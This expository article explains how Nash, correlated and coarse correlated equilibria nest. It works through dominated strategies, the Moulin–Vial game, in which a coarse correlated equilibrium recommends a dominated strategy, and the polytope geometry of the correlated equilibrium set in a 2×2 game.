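# Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium: how the sets nest, and why the coarse one admits dominated strategies

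## Games, dominated strategies and a mediator's recommendations

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people each make a choice and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. An equilibrium is a way of playing that no player has reason to depart from alone. Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, goes back to Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) and assumes that the players choose independently. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978) added what is now called coarse correlated equilibrium. Both allow the players' choices to depend on one another, as they would if everyone took advice from a common source. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coarse set, the widest of the three, can contain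 play that no rational player would choose if free to reconsider. Stating this exactly requires a game, a probability distribution over its outcomes and the idea of a dominated strategy.

### Games and mixed strategies

A finite game in normal form has a finite set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy profile is a combination of one strategy per player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. The players choose without seeing what the others choose, so the profile determines the outcome. Payoffs are utilities, so each player tries only to maximize the expected value of their own payoff.

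With two players a table holds the whole game. One player picks the row and the other the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives the classic Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where:

| | F | B |
|---|---|---|
| **F** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

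A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one choice. Suppose the row player goes to F with probability 3/4 and the column player independently does so with probability 1/2. They meet at F with probability 3/8 and at B with probability 1/8, and otherwise miss each other. The row player's expected payoff is 2 × 3/8 + 1 × 1/8 = 7/8, and the column player's is 1 × 3/8 + 2 × 1/8 = 5/8.

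### Joint distributions, marginals and products

Two players who can talk beforehand or see the same coin toss need not choose independently. A joint distribution covers such cases by assigning a probability directly to every profile, instead of giving each player a separate mixed strategy. If p(r, c) is the probability of row r and column c, and u₁(r, c) is the row player's payoff there, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of p(r, c) · u₁(r, c) over all cells.

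Suppose the two players toss a fair coin and both go to F on heads and to B on tails. The joint distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of (F, F) and (B, B), and each player's expected payoff is 1.5.

A player's marginal is the probability distribution of that player's own action under the joint distribution. For the row player it is p₁(r), the sum of p(r, c) over all columns c. In the coin example, each player's marginal gives F and B probability 1/2 each. A joint distribution is a product distribution if the players' choices are independent, meaning that every cell's probability equals the row's marginal probability times the column's. The coin example is not a product distribution, because the cell (F, B) has probability 0 while the marginals multiply to 1/4. If the players tossed separate coins instead, their marginals would be the same, but each of the four cells would have probability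 1/4 and each player's expected payoff would be only 0.75.

So the marginals alone do not determine the payoffs. In a game with three rows and three columns, a joint distribution has eight free numbers (nine probabilities that sum to 1), while the two marginals together have only four. The other four describe how the players' choices are correlated.

### Dominated strategies

A strategy r strictly dominates another strategy r′ of the same player if r gives a strictly higher payoff whatever the others do, that is, if u₁(r, c) > u₁(r′, c) for every column c. With more than two players, c stands for a combination of the others' strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In Apt's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating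 whatever the other player does. A strategy that strictly dominates all of a player's other strategies, as D does here, is called strictly dominant.

A rational player avoids a strictly dominated strategy whatever he or she believes about the others, including whether they are rational. Suppose r strictly dominates r′ and the row player believes the other player will choose column c with probability q(c). The expected gain from playing r instead of r′ is the sum of q(c) · [u₁(r, c) − u₁(r′, c)] over all columns. Every bracket is positive because r strictly dominates r′, so the sum is positive for every q.

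The dominating strategy may be a mixture. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, use a game that shows this well. The row player chooses among U, M and D and the column player among L, C and R. It is easiest to read with the two players' payoffs set apart:

| | Row player's payoffs against L, C, R | Column player's payoffs from L, C, R |
|---|---|---|
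| **U** | 4, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| **D** | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 1, 1, 0 |

R pays the column player 0 in every row. Neither L nor C strictly dominates R, because L also pays 0 against U and C also pays 0 against M. But tossing a fair coin between L and C gives expected payoffs of 2, 2 and 1 against the three rows, so this mixture strictly dominates R. The argument from beliefs still works, because for any belief about the row, at least one of L and C does at least as well as the coin toss and therefore better than R, though which one depends on the belief.

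*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) counts only dominance by a pure strategy, and R is undominated on that definition. The broader definition, which includes dominance by a mixture, has the better claim to capture rational choice. Under it, a strategy in a finite game is strictly dominated if and only if no belief about the other players makes it a best response, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that a linear program can check for a dominating mixture in time polynomial in the number of strategies, and *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) applies this result to repeated deletion.

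The equivalence has two conditions. One is that in games with three or more players, a belief must be allowed to correlate the other players' choices. In an example from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, Ann plays u or d, Bob plays l or r, and Charles plays x, y or z. Playing x gives Charles 3 if Ann plays u and 0 otherwise, while z gives him 3 if she plays d and 0 otherwise. Playing y gives him 2 at (u, l) and (d, r) and 0 elsewhere. If he believes that (u, l) and (d, r) each have probability 1/2, his expected payoff is 2 from y and 1.5 from x or z. If he assumes that Ann and Bob choose independently, no belief makes y his best choice, although nothing strictly dominates it.

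The other condition is that a player's own choice does not influence what the others do. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the opponent will match his or her choice, cooperating looks better because it yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the argument against dominated strategies does not apply. The argument does apply to a player who has only learned something about the others' choices, because learning changes only q.

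Weak dominance is a less demanding condition than strict dominance. A strategy r weakly dominates r′ if r never gives a lower payoff than r′ and gives a higher one against at least one combination of the other players' choices. In Echenique and Friedenberg's game, L and C each weakly dominate R. A weakly dominated strategy can still be optimal under some beliefs. Suppose top gives a payoff of 1 against both columns, while bottom gives 1 against left and 0 against right. A player who is certain that the opponent will choose left loses nothing by playing bottom.

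A mixed strategy can be strictly dominated even when none of the pure strategies it mixes is. If R is removed from Echenique and Friedenberg's game, U is the best reply to L and M is the best reply to C, so neither is dominated. But a player who mixes them half and half expects 2 against either column, while D yields 2.1, so D strictly dominates the mixture. The recommendations discussed below each name a pure strategy, so only dominated pure strategies matter for them.

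### Deleting strategies in rounds

If no rational player uses a strictly dominated strategy, we can delete it and analyze the smaller game. Other strategies may then become strictly dominated, because the opponents' strategies that justified them have been deleted. Iterated elimination repeats this process until no strictly dominated strategies remain, and a strategy deleted at any stage is called iteratively dominated.

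Each round of deletion requires a stronger assumption. The first assumes only that the player whose strategy is deleted is rational. The second also assumes that this player believes the others are rational, and each later round adds another order of belief. According to Echenique and Friedenberg, a strategy survives m rounds if and only if it is consistent with rationality and belief in rationality to order m − 1.

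In a finite game, the order of deleting strictly dominated strategies does not affect which strategies remain. This is because a dominated strategy stays dominated when the other players' options shrink, so it can still be deleted later. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* derives this order independence and several related results from Newman's lemma. By this lemma, all complete sequences of deletions end in the same game if no sequence goes on forever, which is guaranteed in a finite game, and if any two different deletions from the same game can always be continued until they reach a common smaller game.

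Weak dominance lacks this property, as a two-row example from Apt shows. Against columns L, M and R, the row player gets 0, 1, 0 from T and 0, 0, 1 from B. The column player gets 1 at (T, L) and 0 everywhere else, so L weakly dominates both M and R. If we delete M and R together, the row player is indifferent between the two remaining cells, so both rows survive. If we delete only R, T weakly dominates B. Once we delete B, L then dominates M, so only (T, L) remains.

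### The Moulin–Vial game

Moulin and Vial's 1978 paper asked when correlation can improve on independent mixing. It contained a game that serves as a test case for nearly everything that separates the equilibrium concepts. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, reprint it:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
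| **bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

For the row player, top gives payoffs of 3, 1 and 4 against the three columns and bottom gives 1, 0 and 2, so top strictly dominates bottom. For the column player, left gives 3, 4 and 1 against the three rows and the middle column gives 1, 2 and 0, so left strictly dominates the middle column. This round eliminates no other strategies, because the middle row gives 7 against the middle column, where top gives 1, and the right column gives 7 against bottom, where left gives 1. For the same reason, neither player has a strictly dominant strategy.

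With bottom and the middle column gone, both of those 7s have gone too:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **middle** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Top now beats the middle row 3 to 1 and 4 to 0, and left beats right by the same margins. Elimination leaves only (top, left), worth 3 to each player. Eliminating only bottom first leads to the same cell, because left then strictly dominates both other columns and top is the better reply to left. Two rounds are enough, so the prediction requires only that the players are rational and believe each other to be rational.

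The game is symmetric if the top row is matched with the left column, the bottom row with the middle column, and the middle row with the right column. Any calculation for one player therefore applies to the other after the strategies are renamed this way.

### The mediator

Suppose a mediator outside the game draws a strategy profile from a joint distribution p that all the players know. The mediator then privately tells each player only that player's own part of the profile, which is the player's recommendation. Players are free to ignore their recommendations unless the arrangement includes some form of commitment.

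How much a recommendation reveals about the other player's recommendation depends on how the two are correlated. If the row player is told r, the probability that the column player was told c is p(r, c)/p₁(r). Under a product distribution this is the column player's marginal probability of c, so the row player learns nothing. Forges and Ray use an example of Aumann's in which the mediator picks (top, left), (top, right) or (bottom, left) with probability 1/3 each. A row player told bottom knows that the column player was told left, while one told top thinks left and right are equally likely. The payoffs are (6, 6), (2, 7) and (7, 2) respectively, so each player expects 5. Both players would get 0 at (bottom, right), which the mediator never picks. Independent players with the same marginals would play (bottom, right) with probability 1/9, and each would expect only 14/3.

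The mediator can be any source of correlated signals, and "recommendations" is a convenient name for them. Aumann's original version used a random device with outputs A, B and C. The row player learned only whether A had come up, the column player learned only whether C had, and both decided in advance what to play in either case.

Suppose the mediator in the Moulin–Vial game picks (top, left), (middle, middle) or (bottom, right) with probability 1/3 each. If both players obey, the row player expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 and the column player (3 + 2 + 7)/3 = 4, more than the 3 that each gets at (top, left). Independent play with the same marginals would spread the probability evenly over all nine cells and give each player 19/9, about 2.1. But a third of the time the mediator tells the row player to play bottom. The row player then knows that the column player was told to play right and, if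 the column player obeys, would get 4 from top instead of 2 from bottom. The column player is in the same position when told to play middle.

Whether such an arrangement counts as an equilibrium depends on when the players may back out and what they know at that moment. Given a game and a distribution over its outcomes, the practical question is which equilibrium conditions the distribution satisfies and what those conditions guarantee about how the game is played.

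## Testing whether a distribution is a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium

Testing a distribution for equilibrium means checking that no player can raise their expected payoff by departing from it. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the test covers only departures in which a player commits to one fixed strategy before hearing the mediator's recommendation. For a correlated equilibrium, it also covers departures chosen after hearing the recommendation. A Nash equilibrium must pass the same test, and the players must also choose independently, so a player learns nothing from the recommendation about what the others will do.

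The inequalities below apply to the row player in a two-player game, and the column player's are the same with the roles exchanged. The letter d stands for a row the player considers switching to.

### The three conditions and their origins

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a note of about a page, defined equilibrium through the idea of one list of mixed strategies "countering" another. The first list counters the second if each player's strategy in the first earns the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. For a joint distribution p, this means that p is a product, p(r, c) = p₁(r) · p₂(c), and that for every row d

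> sum over r and c of p₁(r) · p₂(c) · u₁(r, c) ≥ sum over c of p₂(c) · u₁(d, c).

Only pure strategies d need to be checked, because a mixed strategy earns an average of what its pure strategies earn and so cannot beat the best of them. A player who considers deviating knows the other player's mixed strategy but not the choice it will produce. Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

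Aumann's 1974 paper let players act on privately observed events that may be correlated. According to Forges and Ray, the paper's main aim was to study random devices about whose odds the players may disagree, such as horse races, and the name "correlated equilibrium" first appeared in a paper that Robert Rosenthal published the same year. The definition in terms of recommendations is the one that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adopted. A distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation r and every alternative d,

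> sum over c of p(r, c) · [u₁(r, c) − u₁(d, c)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by p₁(r) turns each p(r, c) into the probability of c given r. So the inequality holds exactly when a player told to play r expects, given that recommendation, at least as high a payoff from r as from d. If the mediator never recommends r, every term is zero and the inequality holds automatically. A player considering a deviation knows p and his or her own recommendation, and assumes the others will obey theirs.

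Moulin and Vial removed the recommendation from what the deviating player knows. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, for every fixed row d,

> sum over r and c of p(r, c) · [u₁(r, c) − u₁(d, c)] ≥ 0.

The payoff u₁(d, c) does not depend on r, so the deviation's expected payoff depends only on the column player's marginal p₂. In an equivalent description by Forges and Ray, each player either hands over the move to a device, which draws a profile from p and carries it out, or keeps the move and picks a strategy without learning anything from the device. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if handing over the move is a best reply when everyone else does so.

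Moulin and Vial introduced coarse correlated equilibrium in 1978 to find out when correlation helps. They considered a large family of correlation schemes that includes Aumann's. They proved that no such scheme improves on a Nash equilibrium that gives every strategy positive probability in exactly one class of games, which they named strategically zero-sum. They didn't name the new concept, and described it only as a "simple extension of correlation schemes à la Aumann". Later authors called it "weak correlated equilibrium", and the word "coarse" comes from a 2004 book by Peyton Young, as Forges and Ray report.

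By then other researchers had reached the same set from the theory of repeated play. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan studied strategies for playing a game repeatedly. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, state the property now named after him, which is that in the long run the player has no regret for not having played any one action constantly. If p records how often each profile occurred, this property is the coarse inequality, which compares the player's actual average payoff with the average payoff from always playing d. Hannan's work came 17 years before Aumann's condition, so it was not a relaxation of that condition. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, write that computer scientists rediscovered the significance of this work in the 1990s. Hannan's work is the source of the names "Hannan set", used in *No-regret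 Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012), and "Hannan equilibria", used in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

Economists often distinguish the two correlated concepts by timing. Sandholm (2007), in *Strategic Learning and Its Limits by H. Peyton Young*, calls the coarse concept an "ex ante" notion of optimality, which applies before the private information arrives, and correlated equilibrium an "interim" one, which applies afterward. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) describes the same difference through deviation rules, which specify what to play, possibly at random, after each recommendation. Correlated equilibrium requires that no player gain from any such rule, while coarse correlated equilibrium requires this only for rules that prescribe the same thing after every recommendation.

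A player with three strategies has 27 deviation rules without randomization, since the player can respond to each of three recommendations with any of three strategies. Three of these rules ignore the recommendation. Testing for correlated equilibrium takes only six inequalities per player, one for each of the two alternatives to each recommendation. These are enough because a rule's total gain is the sum of its gains after each recommendation, so a rule with a positive total gain must have a positive gain after at least one of them.

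### Why recommendations can stand in for any signal

Aumann's 1974 definition lets players observe signals of any kind, including ones that contain more information than a recommended strategy. Each player decides in advance what to do after each signal, and these plans form an equilibrium if no player gains by changing theirs alone. If any signalling device can sustain a distribution of play, so can a mediator who draws recommendations from that distribution. A test therefore only has to consider this mediator, not every possible device. Forges and Ray call this result the canonical representation and note that Moulin and Vial had already described it as "a known one (and an easy one to check)".

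The proof merges signals that lead a player to the same action. Suppose the row player plans to play top after either of two equally likely signals, "sunny" and "cloudy". The player believes the column player will choose left with probability 0.9 after "sunny" and 0.5 after "cloudy". Since the plan is part of an equilibrium, top must be a best reply to both beliefs. If we replace both signals with the single message "play top", a player who hears it believes left has probability 0.7, the average of the two. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so a row that is a best reply to both beliefs is also a best reply to their average. The player still has no reason to deviate, and the distribution of play has not changed.

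The same argument works for any number of signals, with each belief weighted by how often its signal occurs. Repeating it for every player turns any device into a mediator that recommends actions directly. The converse is immediate, because a recommendation is itself a signal. The two versions are equivalent only in how often each profile occurs. Forges and Ray, citing work by Bach and Perea, report that the players' beliefs when they choose, and the actions optimal under those beliefs, may differ between the two.

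Aumann used this argument to defend correlated equilibrium without a mediator. In his 1987 paper, he questioned why a player should assume that the others will play their parts of a Nash equilibrium. He instead assumed that players share a prior probability distribution over all states of the world, receive different information, and maximize their expected payoff given that information. Each player's information then acts as a signal, and merging signals shows that the resulting distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, rational players with suitable information can produce any correlated equilibrium.

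The shared prior is essential. In one of Aumann's examples the row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player loses whatever the row player gains:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a shared prior, the only correlated equilibrium is (top, left). But suppose the players have different priors and use only their other two strategies. Whatever recommendation each receives, the row player thinks the profile will be one of the two worth 9 to the row player with probability 2/3, while the column player thinks this probability is 1/3. Each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Neither wants to deviate, because switching to top or left, respectively, would give them only 2. Both players therefore expect to win a zero-sum game. To rule this out, the tests for correlated and coarse correlated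 equilibrium require a single p for everyone.

### Why the sets are nested

In a Nash equilibrium, every row with positive weight in p₁ is a best reply to p₂. The row player's expected payoff is the average of the rows' payoffs against p₂, weighted by p₁. In equilibrium this average equals the highest of those payoffs, which is possible only if every row with positive weight gives that payoff.

If a mediator draws from this product distribution and recommends row r, the row player's belief about the column player remains p₂, because the recommendations are independent. Row r is a best response to p₂, so the row player can't gain by deviating. All the inequalities for correlated equilibrium hold, so every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

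For any fixed alternative d, adding up a player's correlated equilibrium inequalities against d over all recommendations r gives the coarse correlated equilibrium inequality for d. The term for r = d is zero because the player is already playing d. So a player who cannot gain by switching to d after any recommendation also cannot gain by committing to d before hearing one.

The converse can fail because a sum may be positive even when some of its terms are negative. A player may gain enough from obeying one recommendation to make up for a loss from obeying another. This cannot happen when each player has only two strategies. The coarse inequality for one strategy then has only one term that is not automatically zero, the term for the other recommendation, so it is identical to an inequality for correlated equilibrium. The two sets therefore coincide in such games, as Forges and Ray mention,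 including the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A coarse correlated equilibrium that is a product distribution, p(r, c) = p₁(r) · p₂(c), is also a Nash equilibrium, because substituting the product into the coarse inequality gives Nash's inequality. All three concepts therefore agree on product distributions, and every distribution that the larger sets add involves correlation between the players' choices.

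With three or more players, checking that each pair of recommendations is independent does not show that the distribution is a product. Suppose a mediator tosses separate fair coins to choose the recommendations for Ann and Bob, and recommends x to Charles if the coins match and y if they do not. Any two of the three recommendations are independent, but together they determine the third. The test must therefore compare each profile's probability with the product of all the players' marginal probabilities.

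By Nash's existence theorem, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium. The inequalities for correlated equilibrium are linear in p, so any weighted average of distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. Averaging Nash equilibria can therefore produce further correlated equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, a single coin flip that sends both players to F or both to B gives an average of two Nash equilibria. This average is a correlated equilibrium but not a product distribution, so the containment of Nash equilibria in correlated equilibria is strict.

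### A test with three numbers per player

Three expected payoffs for each player are enough to sort a distribution. In each case the other players obey their recommendations.

- The obedience payoff, O, is what the player expects from always obeying too: the sum over r and c of p(r, c) · u₁(r, c).
- The best fixed payoff, B, is the most that a single strategy can earn: the largest value, over all rows d, of the sum over c of p₂(c) · u₁(d, c).
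- The best informed payoff, S, is what the player expects from hearing each recommendation and then choosing freely. For each r, find the largest value, over all rows d, of the sum over c of p(r, c) · u₁(d, c), and then add these values up over r.

S is at least as large as both O and B, because obeying recommendations and ignoring them are both ways of responding to them. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if O ≥ B for every player, which restates the coarse inequalities. It is a correlated equilibrium if O = S for every player, because S − O adds up the most that the player could gain by switching after each recommendation. None of these amounts is negative, so the sum is zero only if all of them are.

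The difference S − B is the value of information, the most a player can gain by choosing an action after hearing the recommendation rather than before. When the recommendations are independent, each one leaves the player with the same belief and the same best reply, so S = B. The results of the previous subsection follow directly. In a correlated equilibrium O = S ≥ B, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium that is a product, O ≥ B = S ≥ O, so all three numbers are equal.

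Three small cases show what the numbers look like. Two use the Battle of the Sexes, once with a single coin and once with a separate coin for each player. The third is a Prisoner's Dilemma from Aumann, with the same payoffs as Apt's except that a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. There a coin toss decides which player defects while the other cooperates. In all three cases both players have the same numbers:

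| | O | B | S | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, separate coins | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one coin | 3 | 7/2 | 7/2 | None |
| Battle of the Sexes, one coin | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | Correlated and coarse |

The arrangement in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3, which is more than the 2 from cooperating every time. It still fails even the coarse test, because a player who always defects gets 6 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 7/2. The case also shows that S = B does not imply independence. Each recommendation reveals what the other player will do, but knowing this doesn't help a player, because defecting is always the best choice.

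### A correlated equilibrium beyond every lottery over Nash equilibria

The single coin in the Battle of the Sexes does nothing that a public lottery over Nash equilibria could not do. Private recommendations can do more. Aumann's 1974 example, in which each player expects 5, comes from this game, which Forges and Ray reprint in full:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
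| **middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

As before, the mediator picks (top, left), (top, right) or (bottom, left) with probability 1/3 each. A row player who hears "top" expects 4 from top, 3.5 from bottom and 1.5 from the middle row. A row player who hears "bottom" gets 7 from bottom, 6 from top and 0 from the middle row. Obeying is best in both cases, and the same is true for the column player because the game is symmetric, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

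The game has three Nash equilibria. One is (middle, middle), which gives each player 4. In another, the row player chooses top with probability 2/3 and bottom with probability 1/3, the column player does the same with left and right, and each expects 14/3. In the third, both players mix all three of their strategies, and each expects 56/23, about 2.4. A lottery over these equilibria gives each player a weighted average of 4, 14/3 and 56/23, which is at most 14/3, so the payoff pair (5, 5) lies outside the convex hull of the Nash payoffs, the set of their weighted averages.

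The equilibrium with payoff 14/3 has the same marginals as the mediator's distribution. Correlation therefore raises each player's payoff by 1/3 without changing how often they use each strategy. For the mediator's distribution, the test gives O = 5, B = 14/3 and S = 5.

None of the three profiles that the mediator may pick is a Nash equilibrium. At (top, left) the row player would get 7 instead of 6 by switching to bottom, at (top, right) the row player would do better with the middle row, and at (bottom, left) the column player would do better with the middle column. The players obey because neither sees the whole profile. If the mediator announced it publicly, the row player would switch to bottom after hearing (top, left). Splitting a signal into two more precise ones can therefore destroy an equilibrium, although merging signals, as the canonical representation does, never will.

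In a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to zero, no such improvement is possible. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, proves that every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player v and the second −v, where v is the value of the game, the most that the first player can guarantee. The same is true of every coarse correlated equilibrium. Whatever mixture the second player uses, the first player has a reply that earns at least v, so B is at least v for the first player and, likewise, at least −v for the second. In a coarse correlated equilibrium O ≥ B for both, so their obedience payoffs are at least v and −v. Because these payoffs add up to zero, they must equal v and −v.

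### A coarse correlated equilibrium that players would disobey

The Moulin–Vial game separates the other two concepts. The mediator picks (top, left), (middle, middle) or (bottom, right) with probability 1/3 each, so every recommendation reveals the other player's. The next table shows what the row player gains by obeying each recommendation instead of playing a fixed alternative, multiplied by the recommendation's probability of 1/3:

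| Recommendation | Instead of top | Instead of middle | Instead of bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **middle** | 2 | 0 | 7/3 |
| **bottom** | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Total** | 4/3 | 4/3 | 3 |

The distribution is a correlated equilibrium for the row player only if none of the nine entries above the totals is negative. The coarse test requires this only of the totals. All three are positive, so the row player can't do better by choosing a fixed strategy than by following the recommendations. But one entry is negative, because a row player told to play bottom would do better with top, so the distribution fails the correlated test. It passes the coarse test because the player must accept or refuse the recommendations as a whole, and the gain of 2 from playing middle instead of top when told to play middle exceeds the loss from playing bottom when told to.

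The row player earns O = 4 by obeying the recommendations. Among fixed strategies, top earns (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3, middle earns (1 + 7 + 0)/3 = 8/3 and bottom earns 1, so the best fixed strategy earns B = 8/3. A player who hears each recommendation before choosing does best to obey "top" and "middle" but play top when told "bottom", which earns S = (3 + 7 + 4)/3 = 14/3.

The column player has the same three numbers but gains by disobeying a different recommendation. On hearing "middle", switching to left gives 4 instead of 2. For both players O is larger than B but smaller than S, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Hearing the recommendation can raise each player's payoff by as much as S − B = 2, but obeying it raises the payoff by only O − B = 4/3.

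If the row player alone disobeys "bottom", the row player's expected payoff rises from 4 to 14/3, while the column player's falls from 4 to 2. If the column player also disobeys "middle", the three draws lead to (top, left), (middle, left) and (top, right), and each player's expected payoff is 8/3.

No correlated equilibrium of this game gives each player 4. Forges and Ray note that the only one puts probability 1 on (top, left), where each player gets 3. They also describe economic models with the same gap between correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Liu proved in 1996 that in a Cournot oligopoly, where competing firms choose how much to produce, the only correlated equilibrium is the unique Nash equilibrium if demand is linear and marginal costs are constant. Moulin and coauthors showed in 2014 that in a class of two-player games including duopolies and public good provision, correlated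 equilibrium adds nothing to Nash equilibrium, but coarse correlated equilibria can give the players substantially more.

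## Describing the sets as polytopes and solving for a point in them

The nine probabilities of a joint distribution in a 3×3 game are the coordinates of a point. Only eight of them are free, so the distributions fill a simplex, the eight-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Each incentive constraint is a linear inequality in these probabilities, so it keeps only the points on one side of a flat surface. There are finitely many constraints, so the points that satisfy all of them form a polytope.

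### Counting the constraints

For a player with m strategies, correlated equilibrium imposes m(m − 1) constraints, one for each pair of a recommended strategy and an alternative to it, while coarse correlated equilibrium imposes only m, one for each fixed strategy the player could switch to. A 3×3 game has 12 constraints for the correlated set and 6 for the coarse set, and a 10×10 game has 180 and 20. When each player has two strategies, both sets have 4 constraints, and the constraints are the same.

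Payoffs enter the constraints only as differences between what two strategies earn a player against the same play by the others. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, show that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlated equilibrium polytope unchanged. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, note that adding an amount that depends only on what the others do also leaves it unchanged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus of 10 for the row player whenever the column player cooperates changes what the row player earns, but not which distributions are equilibria. The added amounts also cancel in the coarse constraints, so the coarse set doesn't change either.

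A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium p that is also a product distribution. For two players with two strategies each, this requires the probabilities of the two cells on one diagonal to have the same product as those on the other. That equation isn't linear, so it describes a curved surface, and the Nash equilibria are the points where this surface meets the correlated equilibrium polytope, possibly in several separate places. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2010) reports that the Nash equilibria of a two-player game form a union of finitely many polytopes. With more players, they can take the shape of essentially any algebraic variety, the solution set of a system of polynomial equations.

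### A 2×2 game worked in full

This version of the Battle of the Sexes is small enough to solve by hand:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Let w, x, y and z be the probabilities of (top, left), (top, right), (bottom, left) and (bottom, right). A row player told "top" earns 3w by obeying and 2x by switching, where both numbers include the probability of hearing that recommendation. Treating the other three recommendations in the same way gives four constraints:

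- told "top": 3w ≥ 2x
- told "bottom": 2z ≥ 3y
- told "left": 2w ≥ 3y
- told "right": 3z ≥ 2x

Together, the constraints limit x to 3/2 of min(w, z) and y to 2/3 of min(w, z). The players can therefore miss each other quite often, but only if they also meet often enough at each of the two places.

The four probabilities sum to 1, so the solid has three dimensions, and at each vertex three independent constraints must hold with equality. The cases depend on which of x and y are zero.

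If both are zero, only w + z = 1 remains, which gives the line segment from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1).

If y = 0 and x is positive, then w and z must also be positive, so the two constraints involving y are slack. The other two must hold with equality, which makes w = z = 2x/3 and gives (2, 3, 0, 2)/7. If x = 0 and y is positive, the same reasoning gives (3, 0, 2, 3)/8.

If x and y are both positive, three of the four incentive constraints must hold with equality. Any three include both limits on x or both limits on y, so w = z and the fourth holds with equality too. The result is (6, 9, 4, 6)/25.

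| Vertex (w, x, y, z) | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 2 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2, 3 | yes |
| (6, 9, 4, 6)/25 | 6/5, 6/5 | yes |
| (2, 3, 0, 2)/7 | 10/7, 10/7 | no |
| (3, 0, 2, 3)/8 | 15/8, 15/8 | no |

The solid is two triangular pyramids joined at their bases, with five vertices, nine edges and six triangular faces. The three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base, and the other two vertices are the tips on either side of it. Four of the faces come from the incentive constraints and two from x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The conditions w ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 add no faces because the incentive constraints already imply them.

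We can also find the Nash equilibria without solving for best replies. Independence requires wz = xy. The limits on x and y make xy at most the square of the smaller of w and z, which is at most wz. The polytope therefore lies on one side of the surface wz = xy and only touches it. If w and z are both positive, equality requires w = z with x and y at their limits, which is the mixed equilibrium. If either is zero, x and y are zero too, which leaves the two pure equilibria. The Nash set is three isolated points, so it is neither convex nor connected.

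At the tip (2, 3, 0, 2)/7, the mediator never picks (bottom, left). A row player told "bottom" therefore knows that the column player will go right, and prefers to obey. A row player told "top" believes left has probability 2/5 and right 3/5, so top and bottom both earn 6/5. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria produces this distribution. But the payoff pairs of both tips lie inside the triangle formed by the Nash payoffs (3, 2), (2, 3) and (6/5, 6/5), so private recommendations in this game add distributions but no payoff pairs that a public lottery could not reach.

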